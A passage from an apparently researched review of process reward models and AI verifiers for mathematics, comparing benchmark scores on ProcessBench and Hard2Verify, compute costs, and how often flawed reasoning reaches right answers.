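| Skywork-PRM-7B | One pass | Dec 2024 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | One pass | Dec 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | Dec 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, eight votes | Dec 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | Dec 2024 | **87.9** |
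| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | One pass | Jan 2025 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | One pass | Jan 2025 | 78.3 |
| R-PRM-7B | Generative PRM | 2025 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 2025 | 74.3 |
| uPRM (14B) | One pass, no labels | May 2026 | 48.4 |
| GPRM-4B | Generative PRM | Nov 2026 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative PRM | Nov 2026 | 75.8 |

In December 2024, the public PRMs did badly, especially on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B's score fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while the score of o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell only from 93.2 to 82.4. On OlympiadBench, the Skywork model accepted 32% of the correct solutions and found the error in 18% of the faulty ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the Monte Carlo labels used in methods like Math-Shepherd are to blame. A faulty step can still lead to the right answer and so get a good label, and this happens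 more often on harder problems.

A month later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released the Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs, trained on solutions where a language-model judge and Monte Carlo labels agreed about the error. The 7B version scored 73.5, beating QwQ with eight votes. It also beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used in labeling its training data, which scored 61.2 as a critic. But even the 72B version scored almost ten points below o1-mini.

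Later generative PRMs have mostly matched these classifiers with smaller models. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) introduce the newest, the Global Perspective Process Reward Model, to fix what they see as two faults in earlier generative PRMs such as GenPRM, R-PRM and ThinkPRM. Those models judge each step without access to their own verdicts on earlier steps or to the steps that follow.

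GPRM judges a solution one step at a time. For each step, it receives the problem, the earlier steps with its verdict on each, the current step, and the rest of the solution. It then writes four short analyses: whether the step is consistent with what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether it is valid in itself. It ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

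Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, first inserted errors into solutions and wrote analyses of them, which GPRM learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GPRM for correct verdicts on difficult PRM800K cases, especially solutions whose error comes late.

The GPRM abstract claims a 5.4-point lead over strong baselines on ProcessBench, which is the 14B model's margin over R-PRM. In the same table, GenPRM-7B ties with GPRM's 4B model and trails the 14B model by only 1.5 points. The table omits the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs, the larger of which is nearly two years older than GPRM-14B and still scores 2.5 points higher. GPRM's real achievement is in model size, since its 4B model slightly outscores the 7B Qwen classifier. The paper includes o1-mini in its list of proprietary models that GPRM outperforms, giving its PRMBench score but only a dash for ProcessBench, where o1-mini leads GPRM-14B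 by 12 points.

The ablations are more informative than the ranking. Before the reinforcement learning stage, GPRM-4B scored 72.3 on ProcessBench. It scored 56.3 without the later steps and 61.1 without its earlier verdicts. Part of the drop may come from removing text the model was trained to expect. Still, the result suggests that seeing the whole solution, as a critic always does and a left-to-right classifier never does, helps a good deal in locating the first error.

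### Training without any labels

Another line of work asks whether a classifier needs labels at all. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the judgements that a language model makes implicitly when it predicts the next symbol. They write a "+" or "−" after each step and read off the probability the model gives to each symbol. For a candidate position j of the first error, the score is

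$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two symbols after a step. If j means "no error", the first term disappears and the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose the model gives "+" the (invented) probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60 after the four cosine steps. An error in step 2 then has the probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.60, and no error at all has 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.15, so the model places the error in step 2.

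Scores for single solutions are unreliable, so the team puts about 13 solutions into one input and scores them together. The marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The team then trains a classifier, uPRM, to pick the error positions that get a high joint score. The solutions come from PRM800K, but the team doesn't use their labels. At test time, uPRM reads one solution at a time, like any other classifier.

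Averaged over the four subsets, uPRM scores 48.4 and the baseline 37.2. The baseline uses the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model to score each solution separately, but it may only choose between "+" and "−". When Zheng and colleagues let the same 14B model write out a check, it averaged 50.5 with one attempt and 52.2 with eight. The unsupervised training therefore seems to recover roughly what the model could already do by writing, but in a single pass. The human-labelled PRM800K classifier scores eight points more than uPRM with half as many parameters, though it starts from a model specialised in mathematics.

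### Does ProcessBench still separate the best models?

ProcessBench still separates PRMs well, with average scores ranging from 26.6 to 78.3. It leaves strong reasoning models much less room to improve. In 2024 o1-mini scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH, and label errors could account for several of the missing points. The two olympiad subsets leave a little more room, but papers on new PRMs rarely test recent critics on them. The critics in the *GPRM* table all date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how a current critic compares with a current PRM.

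Researchers who work with frontier models have moved from ProcessBench to other tests. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) mainly used the Hard2Verify benchmark instead, because ProcessBench's solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to check.

### Hard2Verify: proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, its shortlists, and the Putnam competition for university students. All the problems became public in or after July 2024. Three frontier models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per problem. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs, against about 10% in ProcessBench. A verifier therefore usually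 can't rely on checking or remembering a final answer.

Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step. They had the official solutions for reference. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators judged 58% of the steps correct, but few solutions were correct throughout. Only four of the 72 by Claude Sonnet 4 had no wrong step.

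Annotators mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic is sound. In the guidelines' example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as wrong. When a proof forgets a case, no single sentence contains the mistake, so annotators mark the step that draws the conclusion. Citing a theorem whose conditions are not met also counts as an error.

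This rule resembles the usual convention for training PRMs, so it shouldn't by itself put them at a disadvantage. The demand for justification may well do so, because they are trained mostly on problems with short answers. On one IMO shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general claim that it had shown for only one input. The annotators caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic from ByteDance, accepted the step.

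Each verifier is tested on two tasks, finding the first error and judging whether each step is correct. The F1 score has the same form as in ProcessBench. For the second task, it combines accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on wrong steps.

| Verifier | First error: faulty solutions | First error: correct solutions | First error: F1 | Every step: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 78.6% | **69.7** | **85.8** |
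| gpt-oss-120B | 49.4% | 78.6% | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 81.0% | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 22.8% | 69.0% | 34.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10.1% | 42.9% | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.3% | 97.6% | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0% | 55.6% | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 25.6% | 44.4% | 32.5 | 42.4 |
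| UniversalPRM-7B | 24.4% | 27.8% | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 5.5% | 17.6% | 8.4 | 34.1 |

The best PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, barely half of GPT-5's score. Ordinary prompted models dropped much further. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench with eight votes but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it located the error in 2 of 158 faulty solutions. The 72B classifier scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size and generation. The 7B classifier roughly matched Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. So the critics that outperform PRMs on this test are those that reason at length, and mainly the larger ones among them.

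Weak critics and weak PRMs also fail differently. As critics get weaker, they accept almost every step, and Pandit and colleagues attribute most of the loss in F1 to this. The 72B PRM flags an error in 78% of the faulty solutions but locates it correctly in only 28%, and it rejects 44% of the correct solutions. It accepts about 90% of individual correct steps, but solutions here average nine steps, so each one has many chances for a false alarm.

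Pandit and colleagues say the PRMs perform far below random guessing at identifying errors. Their baseline is a verifier that is right half the time on both faulty and correct solutions. Random guessing cannot reach that accuracy when the verifier must name the exact step. For a nine-step solution, an even guess among the ten possible outputs is right about 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is well above chance by this measure.

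The PRM scores are also based on little data. The team set each PRM's threshold on 100 of the 200 solutions, choosing the threshold that did best across three tasks combined, only one of which was finding the first error. The percentages for the Qwen PRMs fit 18 correct and 82 faulty solutions, so these scores appear to come from half the benchmark. With 18 correct solutions, an accuracy of 55.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points. The ranking of the 72B PRM against Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the 72B PRM and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance.

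The prompt affects scores nearly as much as some differences between models do. When the team derived the first error from a verdict on every step, instead of asking for it directly, GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Having to judge every step seems to help models that can check steps and to hurt some that can't.

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's score. In August 2026 Wang, Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the original prompt for judging every step and got 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own, longer prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the best open model, GLM-5.2, 69.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 on the same task a year earlier, and it seems unlikely that its successor is so much worse at mathematics. The longer prompt limits reports to specific,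 well-supported defects, which probably makes some models flag fewer steps. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern in that 82% of the steps it flags are wrong, but it flags only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

### Where the gap comes from

The verifiers in these tables differ in several ways at once, but some pairs come close to isolating one cause.

The clearest evidence for letting a model reason before it judges comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It scores 37.2 on ProcessBench when it may only mark steps "+" or "−", and 50.5 when it writes out a single check, although the two tests also use different prompts. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to high, its score on judging every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests verifiers on the actions of agents that use software tools, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in finding the first error is 5.3% higher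 with reasoning switched on. But long reasoning doesn't help everywhere. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2-Chat clearly beats its thinking variant on tool tasks that take several turns.

Size also matters, but less consistently. The Qwen2.5 instruction models, used as critics on ProcessBench with eight votes, score 32.6 with 7 billion parameters, 52.2 with 14 billion, 49.3 with 32 billion and 61.2 with 72 billion. Classifiers gain less from size. The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with 72 billion parameters scores 4.8 points higher than the one with 7 billion on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Size can't explain why the thinking model Qwen3-8B scores twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on Hard2Verify, though newer training data might be part of the reason.

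A classifier's performance depends heavily on its training labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 19.9 when prompted as a critic, even with eight votes. The same model scores 56.5 after training on the PRM800K labels and 73.5 after training on the larger, filtered set of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. On OlympiadBench, the prompted version found the error in 7.7% of faulty solutions and the PRM800K version in 35.7%, while both accepted about nine in ten correct solutions, so training helped there mainly by reducing missed errors.

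Experiments in formal geometry support the same point for verifiers that judge whole solutions. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), weighted voting with a trained 7B verifier answered 53.4% of hard problems correctly, compared with 47.3% with an untrained 32B verifier and 42.9% for plain majority voting. The 7B verifier needed hard training examples to beat the larger model, and it reached only 46.2% when trained on just easy and medium problems. Training the 32B verifier as well gave 57–58%. The drop on hard problems resembles the drop in PRM performance from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify, which suggests that training PRMs on labeled frontier proofs might recover part of the loss.

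Voting over eight attempts changed most models' scores by only a few points, compared with QwQ's 22-point gain. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 58.5 to 61.2, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 32.6, because a majority vote can also reinforce a common mistake. Some of QwQ's gain may come from random sampling, which was used for the eight attempts but not for the single attempt. In the single attempt, the model always took the most probable next word, which can trap a reasoning model in repetition.

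On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that taking up to 16 votes from gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting was almost no better than a single attempt. Switching to the high setting raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. More attempts won't reveal a gap in a proof if the model overlooks it every time. Voting can't explain o1-mini's lead on ProcessBench, because o1-mini had only one attempt.

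A critic may also be too lenient, even when it can recognise an error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to make it stricter or more lenient. On Hard2Verify, this method beat a majority of eight votes by 2.2 F1 points with a seventh of the computation. Prompts that ask for strictness need fewer resources, but those that worked best on one benchmark did not work as well on another. Strictness is the critic's equivalent of a PRM's threshold, so a comparison that tunes only one of them is not quite fair.

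These comparisons suggest that the differences among classifiers come mostly from their training labels, and that the gap between classifiers and the best critics comes mostly from long reasoning by a capable model. Both estimates are rough, because in none of the comparisons was the same base model trained on the same labels both as a classifier and as a reasoning critic, and then tested in both forms on hard proofs.

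### What one check costs

A language model is commonly estimated to need about two operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. Suppose, for illustration, that the problem and solution together have 600 tokens and a reasoning critic writes 3,000 more before its verdict. For GPRM, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues measured 19,253 tokens per problem. The count is high because GPRM rereads the solution for every step.

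| Verifier | Tokens read and written | Trillions of operations | Relative to the 7B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B classifier | 600 | 8 | 1 |
| 72B classifier | 600 | 86 | 10 |
| GPRM-4B | 19,253 | 154 | 18 |
| 32B critic, one attempt | 3,600 | 230 | 27 |
| 32B critic, eight votes | 28,800 | 1,843 | 219 |

The difference in waiting time can be even larger, because a model processes many input tokens at once but generates output tokens one at a time. GPRM-4B took 17.8 seconds per problem on eight GPUs. A critic generates far more than 3,000 tokens on hard proofs, and Pandit and colleagues allowed up to 32,000.

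GPRM can judge a step only after the later steps have been written, so a search must first extend every candidate step into a complete solution. In tests by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, this raised the number of tokens by 72%. A classifier can score an unfinished solution directly.

Running a cheaper model several times can find errors more accurately than running an expensive one once. Wang, Singh and colleagues had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120B check each Hard2Verify solution independently and then combined their findings. This jury beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points. It cost 8% as much as Opus 4.6 when a single further call merged the findings, and 15.6% as much when the copies debated them. The result does not show that gpt-oss-120B is the better judge, because the other models each had only one attempt.

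A small classifier is still the sensible choice when a program has to score thousands of steps, as in search or reinforcement learning, and the problems resemble the classifier's training data. On ProcessBench, a 7B classifier does about as well as a 32B reasoning model with eight votes, using perhaps a two-hundredth of the computation. A small classifier is also practical for training other models, since Wang, Singh and colleagues point out that the terms of use of closed frontier models generally forbid using them for this purpose. For a long proof in which every step has to hold, a strong reasoning critic is the better choice, judging by the Hard2Verify scores. However, even GPT-5, when asked directly for the first error, named the wrong step or missed the error in more than a third of the faulty proofs.

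## Can a verifier catch flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer?

A solution can contain a false step and still end in the right answer. Most open PRMs miss the error in at least three-quarters of these solutions, and the best one finds it in about two-thirds. Researchers disagree about how often current models write such solutions.

### How a wrong step reaches a right answer

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, even though 13/34 is about 0.38.

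Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this fraction as an illustration in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied right answers from a model with 4 billion parameters that they had trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. In one of their problems, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model works backwards:

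1. It undoes the y-axis reflection, gets (7, −1), and calls this the position after five applications.
2. It undoes the upward move, gets (7, −3), and calls this the position after four.
3. It undoes the x-axis reflection, gets (7, 3), and calls this the position after three.
4. It repeats the same three moves, passes through (−7, 3) and (−7, 1), and gives (−7, −1) as the starting point.

The error is in the first step. Each application consists of three moves, so by undoing six moves the model has gone back only two applications instead of six. It still gets the right answer because the process turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y), and doing this twice returns every point to where it was. The position after four applications is therefore the same as the starting position. If the problem had involved four applications instead of six, the same method would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong.

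Four annotators helped sort the flawed solutions into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) | 22 |
| Rule from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a pattern true for all n | 21 |
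| "Miracle step" | Writing the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. Adding one line fixes the skipped condition, but a miracle step requires a new solution. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes reproduces an answer memorised from its training data. When they made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems and 63% of the others. They note that this correlation doesn't prove memorisation.

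Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning show whether a verifier checks the steps or only the answer. A verifier that checks only the answer will accept them, while one that checks the steps should reject them. Solutions with wrong answers don't show this difference, because a verifier can reject them without finding the faulty step.

The main ProcessBench score doesn't isolate flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 500 have a wrong answer. A verifier that located every error in those 500 but accepted every solution with a right answer would have A = 65.9% and C = 100%, for an F1 of 79.4. It would outscore Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which gets 71.1 on the same subset, despite missing the errors in the other 259 faulty solutions.

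### How common these solutions are in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions that reached the right answer. The experts found errors in 7 of 200 on GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 on MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 on OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH (51.8%). The share with errors rose with problem difficulty for all the models that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

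A simple calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. Let f be the share of attempts that contain an error and g the chance that a flawed attempt still reaches the right answer. If sound attempts always succeed, the flawed share of right answers is

$$\frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)}.$$

With g = 0.1, the share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning is 2% when 20% of attempts are flawed and 47% when 90% are. Flawed attempts are no more likely to reach the right answer on the hard problems in this example, but the share is higher because far fewer attempts are sound.

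The ProcessBench rates come from solutions written by Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, none of them reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues also balanced the sample so that neither the strongest nor the weakest models dominated. In ordinary use, strong models would supply more of the right answers. The 51.8% is therefore a combined rate for several models, and it is a share of right answers only.

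The rates are also uncertain because the team discarded some solutions, including ones that annotators agreed were flawed but disagreed about where the error was. Discarding those would push the rates down. If the overall discard rate of 30% also held for right answers on Omni-MATH, the 500 that remain came from about 714. The true share of flawed solutions would then be 36% if all the discarded ones were sound, which is still high, and 66% if all were flawed. However, the rates can include solutions whose only error is a missing justification.

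### Which PRMs find the error

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs identify the first wrong step in these 521 solutions. The "average" column is theirs and weights each problem set equally. The last column weights each solution equally, using case counts inferred from their percentages.

| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
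| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 0.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.0% | 18.1% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 14.3% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.3% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 28.6% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.1% | 23.5% | 21.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 42.9% | 36.2% | 12.4% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 17.9% |
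| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 42.9% | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.6% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The GSM8K column covers only seven solutions, so each one changes that score by 14 points and the average by 3.6. Skywork-PRM-7B has the highest GSM8K score because it found four of the seven errors. Weighting all solutions equally, rather than averaging the columns, lowers its overall score from 27.8% to 16.5% and widens the 72B Qwen PRM's lead over the 7B one from 4 points to 10.

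The two Qwen PRMs accept at least 78% of the fully correct solutions on each of the four subsets, so their results don't come from rejecting nearly everything. EurusPRM-Stage2 accepts fewer than half of the fully correct solutions on every subset, yet it finds only about a fifth of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

These figures alone don't show whether the PRMs miss the errors because the final answer is right or would miss them anyway. Subtracting the 521 cases from the full ProcessBench results gives each PRM's accuracy on the faulty solutions that end in a wrong answer. Each cell below gives accuracy on faulty solutions with a right answer first, then on those with a wrong one.

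| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 9.6% / 20.6% | 4.3% / 8.4% | 1.2% / 5.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6% / 47.0% | 14.3% / 19.0% | 13.1% / 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 50.0% / 47.6% | 31.7% / 37.0% | 28.2% / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% / 68.0% | 48.4% / 58.0% | 56.0% / 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6% / 73.8% | 62.7% / 69.6% | 64.5% / 65.0% |

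The first and third rows come from the same base model trained on different labels. With Monte Carlo labels from the Math-Shepherd data, the PRM finds errors on MATH less than half as often when the answer is right as when it is wrong. With human labels, a right answer makes little difference. One would expect this from how Monte Carlo labels work. In the reflection problem, a completion that continues in the same way after the faulty first step reaches the right answer, (−7, −1), so the step gets a good label. The PRM800K classifier still misses most errors when the answer is right, but it misses about as many when the answer is wrong. Its main weakness therefore seems to be in finding errors generally, rather than in missing them because the answer is right.

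The same classifier looks worse in a measurement from February 2026. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each of a set of problems from GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Human raters, aided by arithmetic checkers and code execution, scored the validity of the steps from 0 to 1. The team compared rewards for four groups: sound solutions with right answers, "near misses" with mostly good reasoning but a wrong answer, "lucky guesses" with bad reasoning but a right answer, and solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer.

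The tests covered the PRM800K classifier, the generative PRM R-PRM-7B, and a reward based only on whether the final answer was right. The rewards tracked the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning earned rewards comparable to those of sound solutions, and near misses earned little more than thoroughly bad solutions.

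The result for lucky guesses is more serious than the one for near misses, because a near miss usually does contain a wrong step and a low score may be correct. The comparison also includes programming, which neither mathematics benchmark covers, but it fits the ProcessBench result reasonably well. A PRM that overlooks the error in two out of three lucky solutions would not be expected to score them below sound ones.

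Mang and colleagues gave the verifier a marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that listed what any valid solution had to establish. A trained 4B model used the scheme to score solutions from 0 to 10 and reached an F1 of 0.693 at detecting flawed solutions with right answers. Qwen3-4B, prompted with the six types of flaw, reached 0.549, and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a PRM designed for solutions that contain self-corrections, reached 0.381. (These scores are for whole solutions and are not comparable to ProcessBench F1.) Of the solutions that the trained 4B model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

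### Are such solutions rare in newer models?

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) report almost the opposite of the ProcessBench rates. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions to MATH-500 problems with the reference solutions, and found the mismatch between answer and reasoning "extremely low" for every model tested. They attribute this to mathematics problems having so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one.

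They contrast this with models that read two replies to a request, criticise both and pick the better one, a task where a guess is right half the time. When the models picked correctly, their criticism was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B model trained for the task. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how steps in a model's reasoning depend on each other, also found that some models more often reached the right answer despite errors on the multiple-choice questions of the science benchmark GPQA than on AIME.

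The number of possible answers clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Omni-MATH problems aren't multiple choice either, and half of the right answers there came from flawed reasoning. Most of the flaws Mang and colleagues list are not guesses. Someone who divides by x without checking that it isn't zero will usually get the right answer, however many wrong answers are possible.

The results conflict less when similar problems are compared. MATH-500 comes from MATH, where the ProcessBench rate was 18.8%, not 51.8%. A separate study, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used human annotators and found the same effect of difficulty. As problems got harder, more of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's right answers came from flawed reasoning, as a share of all its right answers. The annotators were allowed to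 overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so the trend doesn't depend on counting every minor error.

Better policy models probably explain some of the remaining gap, because a model that rarely makes mistakes on MATH-500 produces few flawed solutions that could still reach the right answer. The type of model matters as well as its size. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a lower flawed share on AIME for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model than for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

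But stronger models haven't eliminated the problem. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their 4B model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Flawed reasoning produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were chosen, and the samples are very small. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders checked the arguments behind correct final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar answer accuracy but differed considerably in how often they gave a valid proof with the answer.

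The use of a model as judge is the hardest factor to assess. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, so a lenient judge could make such solutions look rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better judge. In tests by Mang and colleagues, its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (F1 0.90) when the prompt described the six types of flaw. It also found many flaws, including 232 skipped conditions and 175 miracle steps in solutions by the 4B model. Using Gemini as the judge therefore doesn't by itself produce rates near zero. However, when asked to compare a solution with a reference, Gemini may miss gaps that it would catch if given a list of specific flaws.

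The definition of flawed reasoning can change the result even more than the choice of judge. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counts a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scores below 0.8 on an integrity scale. On GSM8K, 55.4% of right answers were flawed, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In ProcessBench, only 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K were flawed, though several of the models that wrote its solutions were of similar size and age. This gap must come mainly from what the two studies count as flawed.

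Right answers with flawed reasoning are even harder to count for reasoning models, because these models try out ideas and drop them. According to *ReasoningFlow*, most of the wrong steps in their reasoning are never used to derive the final answer. Counting every right answer with a wrong step would therefore include many solutions whose argument for the answer is sound. Mang and colleagues avoided this by telling Gemini not to count errors that are corrected later in the solution.

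Flawed reasoning behind right answers is probably uncommon when a strong model solves problems that are easy for it, and fairly common when a model works near the limit of its ability. The ProcessBench rates shouldn't be applied to current models, but the MATH-500 result provides little evidence about olympiad problems. Experts would have to apply the ProcessBench guidelines to MATH-500 solutions by current models to determine how much of the difference between the two results is due to the judge, and none of these studies did that.

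### Proofs, where the conclusion is known in advance

A proof problem states its conclusion in advance, so a verifier can judge only the argument. Research on proof grading therefore tests the same ability to catch flawed reasoning, without the complication of a final answer.

The grading studies mostly find that language models are too generous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a model grader with human graders on a scale from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the model gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Sixteen of the 20 largest disagreements involved proofs that were well presented but had fundamental logical errors. Even a grader with more information sometimes made the opposite mistake, giving almost no marks to a correct final proof because the model that wrote it had first tried something that didn't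 work.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports similar leniency on university-level proofs. Model judges tended not to give zero to mathematically coherent text, even when it was irrelevant to the problem. They also rewarded invented proofs of false statements and penalised solvers who pointed out that a premise was wrong.

The most recent of these studies, from October 2026, is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors in them, each meant to lose a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their grades were identical 58% of the time and within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most and equals 1 for perfect agreement. None of the 20 models tested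 agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading without training a new model. Their method has a language model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then has the same model rate how fair each grade is. It makes more attempts at grades that look promising or uncertain. Its agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher than the best earlier grader's. The method depends on the model detecting the error, and planted errors in six problems are a narrow test. But the result makes it unlikely that the misses in ProcessBench are due only to a weakness of small PRMs from 2024.

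## Do process reward models choose better answers than outcome reward models?

The first direct comparison of the two kinds of verifier found little difference between them. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K, then had it write 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. A verifier scored the solutions, and weighted voting picked the answer. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM, a difference of about nine problems.

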